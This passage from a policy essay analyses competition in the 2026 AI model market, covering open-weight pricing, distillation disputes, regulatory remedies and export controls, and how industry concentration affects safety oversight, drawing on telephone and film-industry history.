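An average score also hides large differences between tasks. On the general index that Mozilla used, the best open model was three points behind the closed leader and cost 60% as much. The open model Kimi K3 ranked first at building websites. But on a test of finding several facts in a million-token text, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%. On expert-graded professional work, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led Kimi K3 by 92 rating points. Under the rating system's formula, that lead means graders would prefer Fable's answer about 63% of the time.

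### Why a fifth of the usage brings in 4% of the money

Menlo Ventures estimates that open models' share of business usage rose from 11% to 19% in the year to September 2026. 岳 reports that their share of spending fell from 6% to 4% over the same period.

Prices explain the difference. If open models process a share u of all tokens at an average price of p, and closed models process the rest at an average price of P, open models' share of spending is

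up / (up + (1 − u)P)

In 2026 the average price per million tokens was $0.13 for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. With u = 0.19, the formula gives open models 4.2% of spending. The average open price had fallen from $0.45 a year earlier, according to 财联社's *Anthropic投资人：美国企业的开源支出账单近9成流向中国公司* (2026), while open models' token use grew 22.5-fold. Spending on open models therefore rose about 6.5-fold, but their share of spending fell because spending on closed models rose faster.

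The figures Wheeler cites for closed models, about 80% of usage and 96% of revenue, come from Nagle and Yue's *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (2025), which covers OpenRouter between May and September 2025. Open models scored about 90% as high as closed ones on a test of graduate-level science and cost about a sixth as much.

Open models' low prices explain their small share of revenue, but not why they aren't used more. Nagle and Yue found that open models got 63 to 88% less use than closed models with similar prices and test scores. Alibaba's open Qwen 235B beat OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on tests of science and coding at about a tenth of the price, yet GPT-4.1 had far more users. Nagle and Yue estimate that customers worldwide could have saved $24.8 billion in 2025 by moving to open models that were cheaper and did better on the tests.

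That estimate is probably too high, because it assumes that a model with a higher score is at least as useful in practice. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Fable 5 for everyday work, even though Kimi K3 may beat it on their own tests. The estimate also extrapolates from a marketplace that accounts for about 1% of the market.

In his January essay for Brookings, Wheeler blames the closed developers for locking in their customers. Nagle and Yue list switching costs as one possible cause, along with brand loyalty and distrust of foreign models, and say they cannot separate these causes. Mozilla's survey of developers points to more mundane obstacles. Open models reached production 12 percentage points less often than closed ones. The most common complaints were the cost of computing (27%), security and compliance (26%), and maintenance (24%), while only 17% of respondents said the models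 were not good enough. A company that runs its own model must do work that a closed developer includes in the price.

None of these figures fully covers models that companies run on their own computers. These companies pay for chips and electricity rather than tokens, so there is no token sale to record. Open models' share of usage is therefore higher than marketplace data suggest, perhaps by a lot.

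### Do open models cap prices?

Patience argues that open models "don't need to win market share to set the price", because if a free model is almost as good as Claude, Anthropic can charge only a little more than the cost of running the free one.

The best test so far is DeepSeek's release of its V3 and R1 models around the start of 2025, at about a tenth of its competitors' prices. Zhang and colleagues found that other models' list prices barely moved in the eight weeks from 20 January. List prices rarely change. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had more than 80% of paid revenue on OpenRouter in early 2025, and its price never changed. In the four weeks after Anthropic launched a successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's share fell by three-quarters.

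The price of a given level of capability nevertheless fell by 71% a year, because new models kept arriving that did more for the money. A cap would therefore show up in the launch prices of new models. Menlo's figures allow a rough check. If open models had 11% of usage and 6% of spending in 2025 at $0.45 per million tokens, closed models must have cost about $0.87 on average. The closed price fell by about a fifth in a year, while the open price fell by 71%. Closed models also improved, so customers got more for their money than the fall in price suggests. Even so, a binding cap should have pulled the two prices closer together, but they moved further apart.

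Closed developers may have little reason to follow open prices down. *State of AI* (2026), a study of OpenRouter usage, finds that models priced 10% lower get only 0.5 to 0.7% more use. This understates the effect of price, because expensive models are usually better. Zhang and colleagues adjust for capability and get about 7%. At that rate, a seller that cut its price by 10% would still lose revenue. But Zhang and colleagues warn that their estimate may also be too low, since expensive models may have advantages that tests don't capture.

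Developers cut prices when a close substitute appears, even if that substitute is a closed model. *资本开支越大，领先窗口越短* (心怡, 2026) recounts that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to OpenAI's o3 in June 2025 at a quarter of the price, and OpenAI promptly cut o3's price by 80%. Developers of open models have also raised prices as their models improved. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 at $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, the same as Claude Sonnet. In August 2026, DeepSeek raised its output prices to between 2.3 and 4.6 times their previous level.

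Open weights limit price increases because other companies can run the same model and undercut its developer. Nagle and Yue found 16 companies offering DeepSeek-V3 on OpenRouter, while only OpenAI and Microsoft offered GPT-5. Competition among hosting companies explains much of the low price of open models, but it doesn't directly affect the price of a closed model that can do something no open model can.

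Nagle and Yue also calculated that if open models disappeared and their users moved to the cheapest closed models that were at least as good, those users would pay between $350 million and $1.23 billion more a year, or 1 to 3.5% of the market's total spending. The calculation assumes that closed models' prices would not rise, so it can't show whether open models keep those prices down. It does show that open models already have cheap closed competitors, such as Google's Flash Lite series.

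Open models therefore help hold down the price of capabilities that the leading models had several months ago. The evidence that they limit the price of the newest models is weak. If they don't, that may explain why Anthropic can earn so much even though free alternatives are three months behind.

### Who pays for the next release?

Most of American businesses' spending on open models goes toward Chinese ones. In Menlo's survey, Kimi accounted for 61% of this spending, DeepSeek 15%, Zhipu's GLM 11% and Alibaba's Qwen 3%. Meta's Llama, the leading Western model, accounted for 7%. These shares give an HHI of 4,125 (3,721 + 225 + 121 + 9 + 49), so spending on open models is slightly more concentrated than business API spending as a whole. However, a leading open developer has less power over prices because others can host its model.

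A business can pay an American host to run a Chinese model, so the claim in 财联社's headline that almost nine-tenths of this money goes to Chinese companies doesn't follow. The companies that profit from open models are often not the ones that pay to train them. Cursor, for instance, uses the hosting company Fireworks to run the model it builds on, according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026). Cloutier and colleagues report that Fireworks alone was processing more than 40 trillion tokens a day by August. Moonshot's own recurring revenue was about $300 million a year in July, by 心怡's account. Anthropic took in more than that every two days in the third quarter.

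Developers have several reasons to release weights anyway. A little-known company can win users who would never have tried its paid service. A cloud company can give away a model and charge for the computers that run it. This is how China's large technology companies could afford the price war of 2024 while start-ups could not. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, has called open source more a cultural act than a commercial one.

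Such motives may weaken as a model improves. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025) sets out a mathematical model in which a developer gains more from an open release below some level of quality, and more from a closed release above it. The intuition is that a mediocre model would bring in little money even if kept closed, while the best model in the world would bring in a great deal.

The large developers' behavior fits this theory well. OpenAI released the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, two days before it began selling the much stronger GPT-5. Alibaba publishes some Qwen models but sells Qwen3-Max only through its API. In October 2026 Meta put its frontier model, Muse Wonder, on sale and gave away Muse Spark Open, which it called the most capable American open-weight model. Patience points out that the free model will be good enough for many of the customers Meta needs for the paid one. By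 the start of December, Amazon's Ergo had overtaken Muse Spark Open among American open models.

Moonshot is the important exception, since it still releases the weights of its best models. If the theory is right, Moonshot will be more tempted to stop as it gets closer to the frontier.

Suppliers of computing power have a more durable motive. Nvidia sells more chips if more people run models, whoever trained them. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said that free AI is good for hardware, chips and data centres. This is an example of Teece's theory of complementary assets, in which the owner of a scarce asset profits when the product that needs it is cheap. Amazon's position is less clear because it rents out computers that can run Ergo but also has stakes in Anthropic and OpenAI, which would lose sales to a good free model.

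### Distillation

Open developers can also save money through distillation, which means training their own models on the answers of a stronger closed model. Cloutier and colleagues count distillation among the reasons no technical lead lasts.

Anthropic has publicly accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 by distilling Claude, and wants people to regard the practice as theft. Moonshot had denied this the day before and attributed K3's progress to its own design, which it described in published reports. The accusation may be correct, but copying Claude does not easily explain how K3 took first place at building websites.

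The outcome matters for competition because the leaders have no equivalent of Bell's basic patents. If governments accepted Anthropic's view and could enforce it, followers could still study published research and hire experienced people, but they would have to discover more for themselves, and the gap would probably widen. If distillation continues freely, each leader will spend more on progress than it can recover, and open developers will still need somebody ahead of them.

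### The July letter and the House report

On 24 July 2026 Huang published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, with 25 signatories, including Microsoft, Meta, IBM and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. The letter defended distillation as a common and legitimate technique. The list of signatories grew to 77 in three days, according to 心怡, and to more than 200 within a week, according to the World Economic Forum article.

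Most of the prominent signatories had something to gain. Nvidia and Microsoft sell computing, and venture capitalists invest in start-ups that want cheap models. Hrant Kostanyan, who wrote the World Economic Forum article in favour of open weights, works for Reflection, another signatory. OpenAI and Anthropic were not among the original signatories. A few days before the letter was published, Axios had reported that both were warning policymakers in Washington about Chinese open models. OpenAI signed within a day of publication, after people noticed its absence, and Google signed the day after that. We can infer little from their signatures about what they will release, since both already gave away weaker models while selling their best.

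Closed developers have an equally plain interest on the other side, because they gain if the government restricts their cheapest competitors. These interests don't prove either side wrong, but the letter does show that open weights have wealthy allies in the United States, which the independent telephone companies mostly lacked.

In November the Republican chairs of two House committees examined the use of Chinese models by American companies, including Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of Cursor. They found that the models were popular because they were cheap, adaptable and good, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026). The chairs called the companies' use of the models a security risk and warned that removing them later would take years. They recommended limiting the models' use in government work and supporting American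 open models.

The warning about removal suggests that open weights do not eliminate switching costs. A company that has retrained a Chinese model and built software around it would have to do much the same work to replace it as a company leaving Claude. But it can put off the move for as long as the old model remains good enough and legal to use.

### Independent telephone companies or open protocols?

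Like an internet protocol, a released model stays available whatever happens to the company that created it. If a closed developer bought Moonshot, anyone could still run Kimi K3.1 Pro. By contrast, when Bell bought an independent telephone company, it also got the exchange and the subscribers.

The supply of new models is more like the independents because it depends on particular companies, which can run out of money, sell themselves or decide that closed models would earn more. A protocol needs some maintenance, but nobody has to spend billions of dollars on a new one every few months to keep it useful. If all open releases had stopped on 3 December 2026, when Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the frontier, that model would be 458 days behind a year later. Raschka's examples of leading open models were 64 to 175 days behind when they came out.

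Expired patents gave the independents a more lasting advantage than released weights give today's companies, because the basic telephone remained useful for decades. But the independents had to survive town by town, and each sale to Bell ended local competition. An open release, by contrast, can serve customers in every country where they may legally use it, so one capable developer with a reason to publish is enough to keep new open models coming. In late 2026 there were at least six such developers (Moonshot, DeepSeek, Zhipu, Alibaba, Meta and Amazon), with different owners and motives.

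The market is unlikely to close completely while any developer keeps releasing good open-weight models. Application companies can avoid Windsurf's predicament if they accept a model some months behind the best. Open weights do much less to stop consolidation at the frontier, because the developers most willing to give a model away are usually still behind the leaders.

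## Will governments break up, protect or divide the AI market?

American governments helped to close the older communications industries to competition and later helped to open them. Congress cleared the way for telephone mergers in 1921, and radio licensing kept new stations off the air. Federal antitrust cases later separated the film studios from their cinemas and broke up AT&T in 1984. Lawyers and economists now propose applying to AI many of the measures that opened those industries. Governments have acted on only a few of these proposals, but they have been bolder about deciding which countries may buy which chips and models.

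### Keeping the layers apart

In *The Master Switch*, Wu proposed a "Separations Principle" that would keep apart the companies that create information, those that own the networks it travels over, and those that control the devices and services people use to reach it. *Uncreative Destruction* (Skorup and Thierer, 2012) describes the principle in detail before attacking it. A broadband company could not own a film studio, and a phone maker could own neither. The principle would undo existing combinations as well as block new ones. Wu wanted the FCC to enforce it, with the antitrust agencies as a backup, and hoped that companies would accept it as a norm. In an interview with WNYC Studios, he compared it to the separation of church and state. He feared private censorship as much as high prices, because a company that owns both the network and the programmes can decide what the public hears.

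The AI industry has different layers, so a separation rule could divide it in several places. The AI Now Institute's *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* includes these versions:

- Cloud companies could not develop foundation models, the general-purpose models that other products build on. Google would have to choose between Gemini and its cloud business.
- Developers of foundation models could not enter other AI markets. Anthropic could sell Claude to makers of coding tools but could not sell a coding tool of its own.
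- Chip designers could not invest in AI developers. Nvidia would have had to stay out of OpenAI's $110 billion funding round in February 2026.

None of these rules would lower the cost of a frontier model or increase what customers spend, so by Sutton's formula none would make room for another developer. The first rule might remove one of the existing developers, because Gemini could no longer rely on Google's other profits and would have to raise money as OpenAI does. Separation would mainly help companies that now buy computing power or model access from a competitor. If the rule also covered shareholdings, Google would have to sell its stake in Anthropic, which would make two of the three leading developers more independent of each other.

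### Treating AI as a utility

Narechania and Sitaraman, in *An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence*, draw on the law that governs railroads, telephones and electricity. They doubt that antitrust lawsuits are enough on their own, so they want rules that apply in advance. A lawsuit comes after the harm and deals with one company at a time, and the U.S. Supreme Court has been sceptical about making a monopolist share its facilities. Victims can also sue, but an applications company may hesitate to sue its only model supplier.

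They favour separating cloud services from the layers above. They cite the Hepburn Act of 1906, which barred railroads from carrying the goods of companies they held a stake in. Such a rule is fairly easy to enforce, since a regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business. But a separated cloud company could still favour one customer over another.

To prevent that, Narechania and Sitaraman would add common-carrier duties. A cloud company would have to serve everyone on the same published terms, so a start-up would pay Amazon the same rate for computing as Anthropic does. Developers could have a similar duty to sell access to their models. The rule has to cover price because a supplier could otherwise shut out a customer by charging more than the customer can pay. Regulators of some utilities go further and set prices themselves, at levels that allow a reasonable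 return on investment.

Equal treatment is harder to enforce than separation. If a start-up's requests run slowly, a regulator has to work out whether the supplier is overloaded or favouring its own product, and the start-up may be afraid to complain.

Interoperability rules would make it easier for customers to switch AI suppliers. Telephone companies had to let departing customers keep their numbers, and Narechania and Sitaraman suggest that a common API could do something similar for AI. An application written for OpenAI's models could then send its requests to Google's without new code. They also suggest requiring competitors to use federated learning, in which many participants improve one shared model while each keeps its own data. That would weaken any advantage the leader gets from user data, though this advantage seems small in AI.

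Governments could also help incumbents through licensing. They might require licences for some foundation models to ensure safety, or limit entry to prevent wasteful investment. Ohio's regulator used such a power in 1912 to keep a cheaper telephone company out of New Washington. Licensing based only on safety is easier to defend than licensing that lets officials decide whether the market needs another developer.

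Wheeler wants an expert agency to first guarantee access to compute, models and distribution on fair terms, subject to safety and national security, and then take up auditing and other oversight. He says oversight is impossible without access, because nobody can audit a system they cannot test. This is a weak reason for that order, because a government can require a developer to let inspectors test a model without also requiring it to sell the model to competitors.

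### Objections to separation and price control

The United States has tried structural separation before. In its first and second Computer Inquiries, decided in 1971 and 1980, the FCC required it between telephone networks and the computer services that ran over them. Decherney and colleagues report that the policy delayed useful services such as caller ID, at a cost of more than $1 billion a year, and that the FCC abolished the requirement in 1986. (A federal appeals court set that decision aside in 1990.) They want Wu to explain why the same costs would not arise again.

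Narechania and Sitaraman cite separation and equal access in telecommunications as a success, because these rules let internet businesses grow without the network owners' permission. Both accounts can be true, since separation protected other companies' services while delaying those the telephone companies wanted to offer. In AI, the comparable loss might be the benefit Google gets from designing chips, data centres and models together. Nobody has a good estimate of that benefit, or of how many new products separation would bring.

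Decherney and colleagues point out that the traditional common carriage duty protected subscribers but not competing carriers. Under that rule, an independent Windsurf would have had a better claim to buy Claude than one owned by OpenAI.

Decherney and colleagues raise another objection, which applies to almost any rule. They cite the political scientist Charles Lindblom's idea of "circularity", that the features that let a company dominate a market also let it dominate politics. Wu can hardly dismiss this, since he described the FCC as one of the broadcasting industry's best tools of domination. In a more recent interview on Chicago Booth's *Capitalisn't*, he defended structural separation as "a market solution". That description makes sense if separation replaces continuously supervising prices, though someone still has to decide where one layer ends and the next begins.

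Goldstein and Salib object to utility regulation for a different reason. They rely on work by Philippe Aghion and Peter Howitt, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. In their account, companies innovate most when they face enough competition to need a better product, but not so much that they cannot profit from one.

Suppose a new model costs $10 billion to develop and earns $2 billion a month above its running costs until rivals catch up six months later. It earns $12 billion in total, so it is worth developing. If a regulator halves the margin, the model earns only $6 billion and the developer loses money. Too little competition can also stop the project. A monopolist whose old model already earns $1.5 billion a month would gain only $500 million a month from the new one, or $3 billion over six months, so it would do better to keep selling the old one.

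Goldstein and Salib think AI is already close to the best point between these extremes. Under utility regulation, officials would have to choose which improvements to pay for, when even leading researchers disagree about what will work. Goldstein and Salib also doubt that a government-funded developer would achieve much, because it would have to bid for the same engineers and chips as everyone else. They conclude that the best policy might be "nothing, at least for now", even for a natural monopoly in AI.

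This is a strong argument against price control but a much weaker one against interoperability rules, which don't control a developer's prices or its choice of improvements. It also depends on followers catching up within months. The closest followers are mostly Chinese developers of open-weight models, so a government that banned those models would weaken the competition that makes inaction look safe. The argument also doesn't cover cloud services or chips, where Narechania and Sitaraman find the most concentration.

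### What competition authorities have done

The European Union's most forceful intervention in AI competition concerns Meta's messaging service, WhatsApp. In 2025 regulators began examining new terms for businesses that use AI assistants there. They feared that the terms shut out rival assistants and left users with only Meta's own. Meta then offered to let competitors back in for a fee, but Teresa Ribera, who oversees EU competition policy, said the fee was too high for them to stay in business. In April 2026 the European Commission threatened to make Meta restore free access (Chan, 2026, *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots*).

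On 9 June, the Commission ordered Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free. Meta had five working days to comply with the order, the first of its kind since 2019, according to The Straits Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI chatbots for free* (2026). The order lasts until the investigation ends or until June 2029, and Meta risks a fine of up to 10% of its annual revenue if it disobeys. Meta said it would appeal, and complained that OpenAI and other large companies would get for free a product that European businesses pay for. In the full decision, published in October, the Commission rejected Meta's arguments that rivals did not need WhatsApp and that technical strain justified excluding them, according to MLex's *Meta’s interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission*.

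The Commission acted before finishing its investigation because, Ribera said, competition "can be lost long before a final decision is adopted" (quoted in The Irish Times' *EU orders Meta to open WhatsApp to rival AI agents* (2026)). In the nearest precedent from the telephone industry, AT&T promised in 1913 to open its long-distance lines to the independents, but its terms made the promise almost useless to them. The WhatsApp order restores free access, but it may not make the AI model market less concentrated. Meta has only recently reached the frontier, and its messaging services are one of its few advantages over OpenAI, whose assistant already has far more users.

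The remedies in the American search monopoly case against Google also cover AI. In September 2025, the federal judge refused to make Google sell its Chrome browser, but he banned exclusive distribution contracts for both its search engine and its Gemini app. Google could still pay for non-exclusive placement. The ruling is a little like one of Wu's quarantines because it limits Google's use of its position in search to win the market for AI assistants.

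Authorities have acted more cautiously on the partnerships between cloud companies and developers. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft's investment had not given it lasting control of OpenAI, so EU merger rules did not apply. The US Federal Trade Commission studied Microsoft's deal with OpenAI and the deals that Amazon and Google made with Anthropic. Its staff warned in a January 2025 report that such partnerships could make it harder for developers to change cloud suppliers, but the study ended without a lawsuit. For cloud services in general, the EU has passed legislation. Its Data Act of 2023 requires providers to help customers move to a competitor and, from January 2027, bans them from charging for the move.

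### Division by country

National security shaped at least one older industry, since RCA grew out of the US Navy's objection to a foreign sale. But the American telephone, radio and film markets did not split into rival blocs, so they give little guidance on what would happen if the AI market did.

Such a split looked possible in June 2026. On 12 June the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's newest models, Fable and Mythos, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026). *US order to block foreign access to Anthropic’s top models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the order disproportionate and disabled both models worldwide. The ban covered close allies, including Britain, Canada and Japan. Two days later, Euronews' *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,'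 EU Commission warns* (2026) reported that the ban had prompted a warning from the EU. French and German intelligence agencies turned to European suppliers, according to The News International's *Why did Trump just cut allied nations off from Anthropic AI?* (2026).

Cloutier and colleagues were using Fable 5 for everyday work after Kimi K3 came out in July, so the worldwide suspension was temporary. But it still gave foreign governments and companies a reason to keep a local supplier, even if its model is weaker. It is also evidence against the idea that governments protect dominant firms, because it most directly hurt the market leader.

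Other measures push in the same direction:

- **American chips.** Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of advanced chip technology to China. By the Epoch AI estimate cited earlier, China has received only about 10% of the world's AI compute since then. The controls make it harder for Chinese developers to train large models, but they also give Chinese chip designers customers who cannot freely buy from Nvidia.
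- **Chinese technology.** On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. AsiaOne reported that month, in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, that the draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad but not access through websites, apps or APIs. It also exempts technology that open-source releases have already made public, so it would do little to stop foreigners from using the Chinese models they use now.
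- **Chinese models in America.** The restrictions that two House committee chairs proposed in November cover only federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. A wider ban would remove the developers behind most of American businesses' spending on open models.
- **European capacity.** Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in November 2026 that Europe planned seven "gigafactories", or large AI computing centres, for about €30 billion, as Xinhua reported in *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team*. That is roughly a twentieth of what the big technology companies expected to add to their AI infrastructure in 2026 alone.

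Sutton's formula shows how a divided world market could have more developers but give each customer fewer to choose from. In the earlier example, customers spend $180 billion a year and each developer has fixed costs of $20 billion, which leaves room for three developers. If governments split the market into two equal blocs, and developers can sell only in their own, customers in each bloc spend $90 billion. Each bloc then has room for √(90/20), or 2.1, developers, which in practice means two per bloc and four worldwide. With three blocs of $60 billion, each has room for only one.

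| How the world market divides | Developers worldwide | Developers each customer can choose from | World HHI | HHI within each bloc |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One market | 3 | 3 | 3,333 | 3,333 |
| Two equal blocs | 4 | 2 | 2,500 | 5,000 |
| Three equal blocs | 3 | 1 | 3,333 | 10,000 |

With two blocs, the world market fragments and its concentration index falls by a quarter, but both regional markets consolidate and the index inside each rises by half. With three blocs, the world index is the same as before the split, but every customer faces a monopoly.

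Real blocs would be less tidy. American customers spend more than European ones, so the United States could support more developers. A government might also pay part of a developer's fixed costs, which would let a small market keep a supplier it could not otherwise support. Open-weight models cross borders easily. As they stand, neither the Chinese draft nor the House chairs' recommendations would cut off ordinary private customers.

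A government with only one or two domestic developers would also find it harder to be strict with them. If Europe had only one frontier developer, breaking it up would leave Europe dependent on foreign ones again. An antitrust official may see a merger such as the one between Cohere and Aleph Alpha as a loss of competition, while a defence minister may see it as creating a stronger national supplier.

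### Policies for an uncertain market

Gahntz, a technology policy adviser who writes mainly for a European audience, thinks governments should plan for all four scenarios in *Who Wins AI?* rather than just one.

| Scenario | Are models interchangeable? | Capital needed | Who gains, besides suppliers of chips and compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | Yes | Low | Application developers and companies that control distribution |
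| Brent Crude AI | Yes | High | Other owners of infrastructure, with an opening for application developers |
| Specialized Frontiers | Only general-purpose ones | Low | Companies with their own data and expertise in one field |
| Big AI | No | High | The few frontier developers |

The business market at the end of 2026 looks most like Big AI, because companies spend heavily on the newest models even when older ones are almost free. The consumer market is closer to Brent Crude AI, because people increasingly treat assistants as interchangeable. The market could still move towards any of the four scenarios.

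Some policies suit only some of these futures. Price controls on models would be pointless under Generic AI, where competition already keeps prices low. Barring cloud companies from developing models would also matter little under Generic AI, but under Big AI it would affect some of the few firms that can afford to build a frontier model.

Gahntz looks for policies that help in all or most of the scenarios, and recommends requiring interoperability, making it cheaper to switch cloud suppliers, using public money to buy from alternative suppliers, and attaching conditions about market structure to public spending on AI. Compute suppliers do well in every scenario, so customers always benefit from being able to change cloud companies easily. These modest measures also avoid most of Goldstein and Salib's objections, since none of them limits what a developer can earn from a better model.

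Conditions on public spending may matter most where governments want their own AI industry. Narechania and Sitaraman raised this issue about the American CHIPS Act of 2022, which committed $52.7 billion to semiconductor programmes. They pointed out that subsidies can strengthen the leading firms or help new ones, depending on who receives them. The same applies to the €30 billion for Europe's gigafactories. It will create a national champion if one favoured developer gets most of the computing time, but it could lower the cost of entry for several developers if the centres have to rent computing time to any qualified developer on equal terms.

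## What would each outcome mean for oversight and safety standards?

AI safety researchers have argued that a small number of developers is easier to monitor, as Vipra and Korinek note. Three developers receive about 95% of what businesses spend on AI model APIs, so a safety inspector could cover most of that market by visiting three companies. In a fragmented industry, the inspector would have many more companies to visit. Demirer and colleagues counted 85 developers on a single marketplace at the end of 2025, and some developers work in countries that might not let a foreign inspector in.

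Ease of inspection is only one consideration. The table lists what one might expect from each outcome on five points. The history of the older industries and the events of 2026 support some of these expectations better than others.

| Question | A few developers | Many developers |
|---|---|---|
| How many must a regulator inspect? | Three or four, each with several models | Dozens, some of them abroad |
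| Can one afford to delay a release? | More easily, since fewer rivals can overtake it | Less easily, unless its rivals delay too |
| Can anyone enforce a standard? | Yes, if the leaders control something outsiders need | Mainly through law, or through hosts and data centres |
| What happens after a failure? | It may affect most users at once | It affects fewer users, but failures happen more often |
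| Who can resist abuse of power? | Few people, since there is hardly anywhere else to go | Customers, staff and researchers who can go elsewhere |

### Hollywood's Production Code

In 1915 the U.S. Supreme Court allowed states to censor films, and the film companies faced a growing number of state and city boards with different rules. They preferred to police themselves. Koppes describes in *Show Stoppers* how their trade association, under former Postmaster General Will Hays, introduced a Production Code in 1930 that was written by Daniel Lord, a Jesuit. Under the Code, the companies promised that films would show sin and crime punished in the end and would uphold family, church and state.

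For four years the Code had little effect. Weekly cinema attendance fell from about 80 million in 1930 to 55 million in 1933, and the studios tried to win people back with films about sex and gangsters. Each studio gained by breaking the Code, even though together they risked boycotts and federal censorship. A studio that disagreed with the association's censors could appeal to a jury of executives from other studios. The jury usually sided with the studio, since any juror might need the same favour later.

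In 1934, after a Catholic boycott in Philadelphia had cut receipts at neighbourhood cinemas by 15 to 20%, the association set up an office to approve every script and finished film. The major companies' distribution chains handled only films with the office's seal, and a studio that released a film without one faced a $25,000 fine. Appeals now went to the association's board in New York, which rarely granted them. The major companies owned only about a fifth of American cinemas, but those cinemas brought in 50 to 80% of box-office revenue, so a producer would struggle to make money from a film that broke the Code.

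This arrangement lasted almost two decades. In 1953, five years after the Paramount decision, Otto Preminger released *The Moon Is Blue* without a seal through independent distributors and made a profit.

The Code is therefore good evidence that a few firms can enforce a standard, but their small number was not enough on its own. The same eight companies failed to follow the Code from 1930 to 1934, and succeeded once they had an inspector, a penalty and control of the best cinemas. The nearest equivalent in AI would be an agreement by the large cloud companies and app stores to carry only approved models.

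The Code also suppressed a great deal of speech. Wu thinks it would have been impossible if the large studios had not wiped out the independents. Decherney and colleagues reply that the studios wanted the Code because it made stories more predictable and helped films get past state censors. Both can be right, and the combination is more worrying than either alone, because a company that profits from a restriction has no reason to fight it on behalf of its customers. If AI consolidated into three developers and they all trained their models to avoid a political subject, they could suppress discussion of it without a government ban.

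A seal of approval can also keep competitors out. In 1909 the Edison Trust agreed to submit its films to a review board, and the board's seal further tied cinemas to the Trust's films.

### Hush-A-Phone and Carterfone

AT&T wrote a safety standard and enforced it against companies whose products competed with its own. Its terms of service barred customers from attaching any device that the telephone company had not supplied.

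The Hush-A-Phone was a cup that snapped onto a telephone to keep people nearby from overhearing the speaker. Its maker had sold more than 125,000 since 1921. AT&T told users and dealers that its terms prohibited the device, and some dealers stopped selling it. The maker complained to the FCC in December 1948. Seven years later the FCC ruled for AT&T, on the grounds that the cup made the speaker's voice quieter and less distinct.

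The D.C. Circuit's *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (1956) reversed that ruling. The judges saw no finding that the device harmed the telephone system or the public. Only the two people on the call would notice the muffled sound, and a customer could produce the same effect by cupping a hand around the mouthpiece. The judges also thought it unfair that AT&T could sell equipment until the FCC stopped it, while a competitor had to wait for the FCC's permission.

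AT&T next banned the Carterfone, a cradle that connected a telephone call to a two-way radio. It argued that the company responsible for the network needed absolute control over every part of it. The FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968) found that the device did no harm and struck down the ban because it covered both harmless and harmful equipment. AT&T could still set reasonable technical standards.

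AT&T used that permission to require a connecting device between its network and other companies' equipment. Critics complained to the FCC that the new terms still banned some equipment whether or not it was harmful. By 1974 there were nearly a hundred kinds of connecting device, according to History of Computer Communications' *CPE Certification and Computer Inquiry II*. State regulators studied 1,523 cases of trouble and concluded that customers' own equipment had made service worse. Five weeks later the FCC reported that the data showed no statistically meaningful difference between that equipment and the telephone companies'.

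In 1975 the FCC replaced AT&T's judgement with 112 pages of procedures and technical specifications. Any equipment that met them could connect directly, and AT&T had to certify its own products too. Court challenges delayed the scheme until 1977, almost 29 years after Hush-A-Phone's complaint.

A leading AI developer that calls a competitor's model unsafe may be right, but it also gains if officials agree. The appeals court's test is useful here because it depends on whether a product harms people other than its users. Some AI models would fail that test. A model that helps someone break into computers harms strangers who never agreed to use it, while a muffled telephone call inconveniences only the two people on the line.

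### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees. Vipra and Korinek expect a concentrated AI market to make this more likely, because the companies have more money at stake and will lobby harder. They point out that capture would weaken every other safety policy, since those policies depend on regulators to enforce them.

Hays showed what a few companies could do with one good lobbyist. In 1922 Massachusetts held a referendum on film censorship, and by one estimate his association spent $150,000 opposing it. Cinema staff telephoned their friends, and cars with posters drove past the polling stations. The proposal lost by 563,173 votes to 208,252, although an alliance of churches supported it. Hays also stopped bills against block booking in congressional committees.

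Safety rules can help large companies. Suppose it costs $50 million a year to comply with a new law. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue in 2026 was about $68 billion at an annual rate, so the law would cost it less than 0.1% of its revenue. Cohere, which had revenue of $240 million in 2025, would pay 21%. A leading developer could sincerely support such a law and still benefit from the heavier burden on smaller rivals.

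Regulatory capture isn't automatic, though. After the American midterm elections, Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the AI industry's campaign groups had done poorly and that groups favouring safety rules had done well.

Concentration also gives governments more power over what people can do with AI. In June 2026 one order to one company led to the worldwide shutdown of two leading models. This power is useful if the models are dangerous, but officials could also use it against models whose output they dislike. In either case, customers are better off if they have another supplier.

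### The race model

The best-known mathematical argument that fewer developers are safer comes from Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, n teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is

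c − s

The team with the highest score wins. Its AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins, and if e is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

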